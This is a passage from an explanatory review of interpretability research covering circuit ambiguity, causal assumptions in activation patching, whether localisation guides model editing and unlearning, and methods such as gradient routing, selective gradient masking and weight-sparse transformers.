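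The experimenters also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of only three neurons and a single output. The small final part contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the first part has at least one valid circuit, that circuit can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. The result shows that the ambiguity can persist within a larger network trained on real images, but the experimenters deliberately made the final part tiny, and the ambiguity may be less severe in a network without such a part.

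The paper argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. That is reasonable, but its tests were fairly weak, since a circuit only had to give the right answers with everything else removed. A completeness test, which also removes parts of the circuit and compares it with the network, could have rejected some of the 85 circuits.

### Whether the explanation has to be unique

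A pragmatist may reply that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it predicts what the network does and lets someone control it. Classical mechanics is a precedent, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

This reply works only when the rival explanations predict the same results for every intervention the user cares about. In the OR network, a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B make the same predictions about ordinary inputs. But if an engineer trusts the first circuit and removes A to disable the behaviour, the behaviour will continue because B still produces it. An explanation used for control must therefore correctly predict the effects of interventions as well as the network's answers.

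*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view. It accepts that different purposes call for different explanations. But once a researcher has fixed the questions an explanation should answer, the form it may take and how to measure its errors, which explanation is best becomes a factual matter. If several explanations tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

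### Underspecification and overdetermination

Ties between explanations can arise for two reasons, which need different remedies. The first is underspecification, where the data and the rules for acceptable explanations allow more than one. For example, many dictionaries can reconstruct the same states. Stricter rules reduce this problem.

In overdetermination, the rival pathways are all real, so preferring simpler explanations does not help and can make the problem worse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this for the OR network. Let the input X be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A candidate circuit's prediction is the output computed with every component outside the circuit set to 0, so the circuit also predicts that intervening on those components has no effect.

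| | Error rate on ordinary inputs | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | – | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | p | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, A alone, B alone, and the two together are all perfect circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the one with both components, which is the only one that describes the whole network, and leaves the other two tied. No rule that treats A and B alike can break this tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

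Two additional interventions resolve the question, since only the circuit with both components predicts their results. If at least one candidate circuit predicts every result, adding interventions can only shrink the set of circuits that do. Swapping activations between runs, such as setting A to 1 when X is 0, can therefore separate explanations that ordinary faithfulness scores cannot. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion works for the same reason, because it compares the circuit with the network after further interventions.

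In this example, the researcher already knows which components to intervene on. In a large network, a backup component may respond only on some prompts or only after several other components have been removed, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would reveal it. Researchers who use richer interventions also need to limit the explanations they test, because non-linear maps can align almost any algorithm with a network.

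### Stating the assumptions

If the tests leave several explanations standing, a claim to have found *the* circuit depends on assumptions that rule the others out. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that every paper making a causal claim should state these assumptions. For activation patching, they name three:

1. The components under study include every pathway that produces the behaviour.
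2. Patching does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.
3. The metric captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

A high faithfulness score does not directly test any of these. Lin and Liu put this as "validation is not identification". Their proposal follows econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to state the assumptions behind it. Authors would have to say in the abstract whether their claim is causal and how they support it, then list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each main assumption, they would provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of evidence that would count against it. They would also explain how their conclusions would change if it failed.

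To show that current practice falls short, Lin and Liu examined ten papers. None had a dedicated section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two. Two people also found no dedicated section in a larger sample of 30 papers, but this adds little because they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, not the main text where such a section would appear. They often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and do not claim that the figures represent the field.

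The case for disclosure does not depend on those counts. Barez and colleagues cite several recent papers with a related demand, that interpretability claims be falsifiable and reproducible.

Lin and Liu consider three objections. One is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They answer that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language, and that other authors can describe their results without such language. Another is that formal requirements are premature in a young field. They reply that they ask authors only to state what their experiments already assume, not to adopt a particular theory of causation.

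The remaining objection, that authors would fill the new section with standard phrases, is harder to answer. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers should distinguish real tests from empty checklists, but this requires reviewers to have the time and knowledge. A paper can also disclose a weakness without a dedicated section. Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating that their circuit has to include every pathway, but Wang and colleagues tested whether it was complete and reported that their greedy search found large gaps.

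## Whether location tells where a capability can be changed

Researchers often locate a capability because they want to change it. Zhang and colleagues organise their survey in that order, with locating as the diagnosis and steering as the intervention. This approach assumes both that a component carries the capability now and that changing its weights is the best way to change the capability. Patching and ablation test only the first assumption.

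### A chain of three stages

Suppose a model places landmarks in cities using three stages that read from a shared state and add to it. Stage 1 looks up the landmark and adds 1 for Paris or −1 for Rome. Stage 2 adds 0. Stage 3 outputs "Paris" if the total is positive and "Rome" if it is negative. An engineer wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome without changing any other answer. The table gives each stage's recovery when patched from a run on the Eiffel Tower into a run on the Colosseum, and the result of changing its weights:

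| Stage | Recovery | Change to the weights | Landmarks that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, lookup | 1 | Add −1 for the Eiffel Tower | Only the Eiffel Tower |
| 2, idle | 0 | Add −2 for the Eiffel Tower | Only the Eiffel Tower |
| 3, readout | 1 | Exchange the two outputs | All of them |

Patching stage 2 has no effect, but the landmark's name is still in the shared state, so the engineer can train this stage to respond to it. Stage 3 is a bad place for the edit, even though patching it gives the highest possible recovery, because its weights are used for every landmark.

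The edit to stage 2 leaves the old fact in the network. Stage 1 still adds 1 for the Eiffel Tower, so a probe between the two stages could read the old answer, and reversing the edit would restore the old output. This matters when the goal is to delete the fact, not just to change the output.

### Tracing effects and edit success

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the effect of restoring five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time, then edited the fact separately at each of nine layers.

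Their main editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one MLP block:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

The vector v matches the pattern of neuron activations that the subject produces, and u is what the block then adds to its output. ROME's developers had chosen layer 6 of GPT-J because of causal tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues measured an edit's success by its rewrite score,

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

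where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how well editing it worked was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. If facts were easiest to edit where they are stored, the correlation should be positive. Edits within layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method normally edit, also worked on many facts that causal tracing placed outside those layers.

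ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last. With so little variation among the other layers, even a good measure of location could not have predicted much. Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit, some of which left more variation to explain, and three other editing methods. The table gives the share of the variation in rewrite scores that they could predict from the choice of layer alone, and from the layer and the tracing effect together:

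| Purpose of the edit | ROME: layer | ROME: layer and tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer | Fine-tuning five layers: layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the true answer with a false one | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 0.294 | 0.310 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Erase the true answer | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| Strengthen the true answer | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.424 | 0.436 |
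| Produce the true answer although noise hides the subject | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.634 | 0.666 |

Tracing results explained little more of the variation even where the choice of layer left most of it unexplained, so the high scores of ordinary ROME edits cannot fully explain the result. The largest gain, 3.2 percentage points, came from the last kind of edit, which uses the same noisy input as causal tracing and aims for the same answer. Even for this edit, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

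A fact spread over many layers might be editable in any of them because each stores part of it. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding the tracing results raised the share of variance explained only from 0.927 to 0.929.

### Two replies

Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing finds where the model's states carry a fact during a run, whereas editing requires knowing where a change of weights would alter the answer. They suggest that many layers could store any given fact and that some happen to do so. This would explain why ROME works at so many depths, but they did not test the idea. They also note that it would be surprising, since swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

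On this view, a successful edit is not evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. Many earlier studies checked a claimed location by changing the component there and observing the expected change in behaviour. In the three-stage chain, the same check would wrongly confirm stage 2 as the location.

Another possibility is that causal tracing locates facts poorly. Zhang and Nanda found that its peak depends on how the experimenter corrupts the subject, which partly supports this explanation. However, Hase and colleagues got the same result when they located facts by setting activations to zero in clean runs, so the noise used in tracing is not the only cause.

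The other reply is that a more detailed account of the mechanism does help. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) separate methods that measure only a component's effect on the output from methods that identify its role. In the three-stage chain, an output-based method cannot distinguish the lookup from the readout, because both have a recovery of 1. Changing the readout leaves the fact available to any other component that can read it.

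They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play one of three sports. To find the lookup, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers to make the models assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. They compared this with updating the whole network and with updating an equal number of parameters in components chosen by causal tracing or at random.

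Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where the edited models chose the new sport more than 40% more often than models edited elsewhere. The experimenters then retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

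The retraining result is good evidence that the edits left different amounts of the original knowledge in the model, because the test athletes did not appear in the retraining data. But it comes from a single task. On a second dataset of varied facts, retraining recovered hardly anything, regardless of which components had been edited. The test was uninformative when the experimenters gave every player of one sport a new sport, because a model retrained on half of the players could infer the answers for the other half.

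Guo and colleagues also report that probes were least accurate at recovering the original sport after edits to the lookup layers. This is weaker support because they had used similar probes to choose those layers.

### Located and random updates

Later comparisons have been less favourable to updates that target located components. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 result that the success of unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) does not causally depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select.

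*CircuitKIT* (2026) tests whether updating located parameters improves a task more than updating random ones. The experimenters fine-tuned language models on 500 yes-or-no questions, changing either the parameters that a circuit search ranked highest, an equal number of random parameters, or all parameters. Over 16 combinations of model and search method, the difference in accuracy between located and random updates averaged −0.001.

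Restricting the update protected the rest of the model, but the location of the update made no difference. In Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity on general text rose from 11.05 before training to 12.0–14.1 after located updates, 11.7–13.9 after random ones, and 14.2–22.0 after updates to the whole network. Comparing located updates only with full fine-tuning would have made the circuit falsely appear responsible for this protection. These results concern adding skill, so they don't contradict Guo and colleagues' finding about how easily knowledge returns after it is removed.

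A located set can also work well simply because it is large. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) varied the number of components that fine-tuning could change on an arithmetic task. Performance was best with 3,000 to 3,500 components, nearly 80% of those available. At that size, a located update is almost the same as an update to the whole network. The paper suggests that the larger sets include components that matter little in the original model but become important as the weights change. Locating a circuit before training cannot identify these components.

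The training method also affects which parts of a network change as it improves at mathematics problems. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) measured how far the trainable weights moved when training was not restricted to a circuit. Under GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the mean squared change was 1.4 to 2.1 times as large for weights in the circuit as for random weights. Under supervised fine-tuning, weights in the circuit moved less than random ones.

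When an update to located parameters fails, it is hard to tell whether the location was wrong or location doesn't matter. *LACUNA* points out that comparing localisation methods with each other measures only how well they agree. It therefore fixes which parameters will store a piece of knowledge before the model is trained on the data, so that the true location is known. Fixing the location in advance can also make it possible to remove a capability.

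### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of a network learn from which examples. During training, backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss backwards from each component to the components it reads. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient on each connection by a weight α that depends on the training example:

routed gradient at v = Σ α(v, u) · (routed gradient at u) · ∂u/∂v

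where the sum runs over the components u that read v. Ordinary training has α = 1 everywhere, and α = 0 blocks the gradient. The forward pass stays the same, so every component still helps to predict every example.

One removal method adds extra neurons to some layers, routes the unwanted material to them during training, and deletes them afterwards. A short period of training on other text then repairs some of the general damage. In a test with a small model trained on children's stories, the unwanted material was any story that mentioned forests or trees.

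When only some of these stories had labels, this procedure removed more of the capability than leaving the labelled stories out of training did, even after the experimenters retrained the models on 64 of the unwanted stories. When all of them had labels, leaving them out was more robust. The procedure also worsened performance on the other stories, and the loss grew as the experimenters routed more text.

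Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage with incomplete labels to an effect they call absorption. Labelled examples create useful features in the reserved neurons. These features also help predict similar unlabelled examples, which reduces the error that would otherwise train other neurons to learn the same thing. A competing method used one module for labelled unwanted stories and another for everything else. It did not have this effect, because the reserved module took no part in predicting the unlabelled unwanted stories, so the main module had to learn them.

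In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then measured the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

| Text | Original loss | After deleting the neurons | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology texts used in research on hazardous knowledge | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
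| The same, not counting the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deleting the neurons harmed performance on general text slightly more than on biology, so deletion alone was not selective. The damage became selective only after 32 training steps on general text and 20 steps on two biology examples. Perplexity was then about 20% above its original level on biology and 3% above on general text. The effect extended beyond the 20 routed tokens, as expected from absorption, but training on two examples is a mild test of whether the knowledge returns.

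### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version that blocks updates to the weights themselves. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer of a model with 254 million parameters, then trained it on Wikipedia with biology as the unwanted subject:

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
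|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| A tenth of the other articles | Reserved weights set to zero | All except the reserved weights |
| The rest | Whole network | All |

The second treatment trains the model to handle other subjects without the reserved weights, so deleting them at the end does less general harm. The third allows the reserved weights to also store biology knowledge from articles with other labels.

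At any given loss on general subjects, the model after deletion was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. This was true even when Shilov and colleagues also left medicine, chemistry and environmental science out of those models' training data. Performance on general subjects dropped by about as much as it would from training with 5% or 6% less compute.

They then fine-tuned all the weights on a mixture of biology and other articles, and measured how long each model took to match the biology loss of a model trained on everything:

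| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning applied to a finished model (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Training without biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Training without biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The model relearned biology about as slowly as models that had never trained on the biology articles, which suggests that little of this knowledge remained outside the reserved weights. But some of the delay may reflect general damage, because the later stages of relearning followed the same course as in a model trained without biology whose training was stopped early to match the first model's general loss. The comparison with RMU also does not isolate the effect of location, because RMU is applied after training and masking is applied throughout it.

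Shilov and colleagues measured leakage into the other weights more directly in a bilingual story model, treating Spanish as the unwanted material. When 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled, the model did as well on Spanish after deletion as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Leakage fell as model size rose from 8 to 64 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured loss rather than any dangerous ability. They expect that someone could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

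### Weight-sparse transformers

Gradient routing requires choosing the capability in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead tried to make every capability more compact. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

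Researchers tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it to a set standard while every other component stayed at its mean activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance on its task.

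The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the network in total, so they may also contribute to other tasks. Removing them shows that the model needs them for this task, but not that it would keep its other abilities without them.

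A circuit for closing nested lists estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. As this predicts, the complete model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps between their internal states. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped this change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect. A location found in a sparse model can therefore show where to intervene in an ordinary one, although these experiments changed activations, not weights.

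The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several components that also did other work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) nevertheless reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

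### Whether capabilities have to be distributed

The masking experiments show that the kind of transformer that ordinarily spreads knowledge of a subject throughout its network can hold most of it in a small reserved part, with modest drawbacks, if training directs it there. The ordinary training objective has no term that rewards keeping a capability in one place, so capabilities are widely distributed in ordinary models partly because of how those models learn.

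*Circuit Condensation* (2026) supports this with models that had already finished ordinary training. The experimenters repeatedly removed connections from a circuit, either freezing the model's weights or adjusting them, with the procedure otherwise the same. The circuits from frozen models were larger in 29 of 32 comparisons, by an average factor of 7.4. The adjusted models had to stay within 5% of their original perplexity, so their circuits did not shrink because the models lost general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced circuits to only about half the size of those in the frozen models.

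Weight-sparse models need far more compute, which is consistent with these results because weight sparsity is a harder constraint to meet. It restricts every computation in the network, while masking confines one subject to a group of neurons and allows any code within that group. The extra compute suggests that dense, overlapping codes make networks considerably more efficient. The factor of 100 to 1,000 probably overstates this advantage, since Gao and colleagues attribute part of the extra compute to neurons that stop working during training and to software that handles sparse matrices poorly.

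Some overlap also comes from the capabilities themselves. Cloud and colleagues note that much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons is ordinary biology, so removing all of it would damage legitimate uses wherever the network stored it. A model's internal organisation can add to this damage. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. For the same amount of forgetting, models whose representations overlapped less lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep, with all three methods tested.
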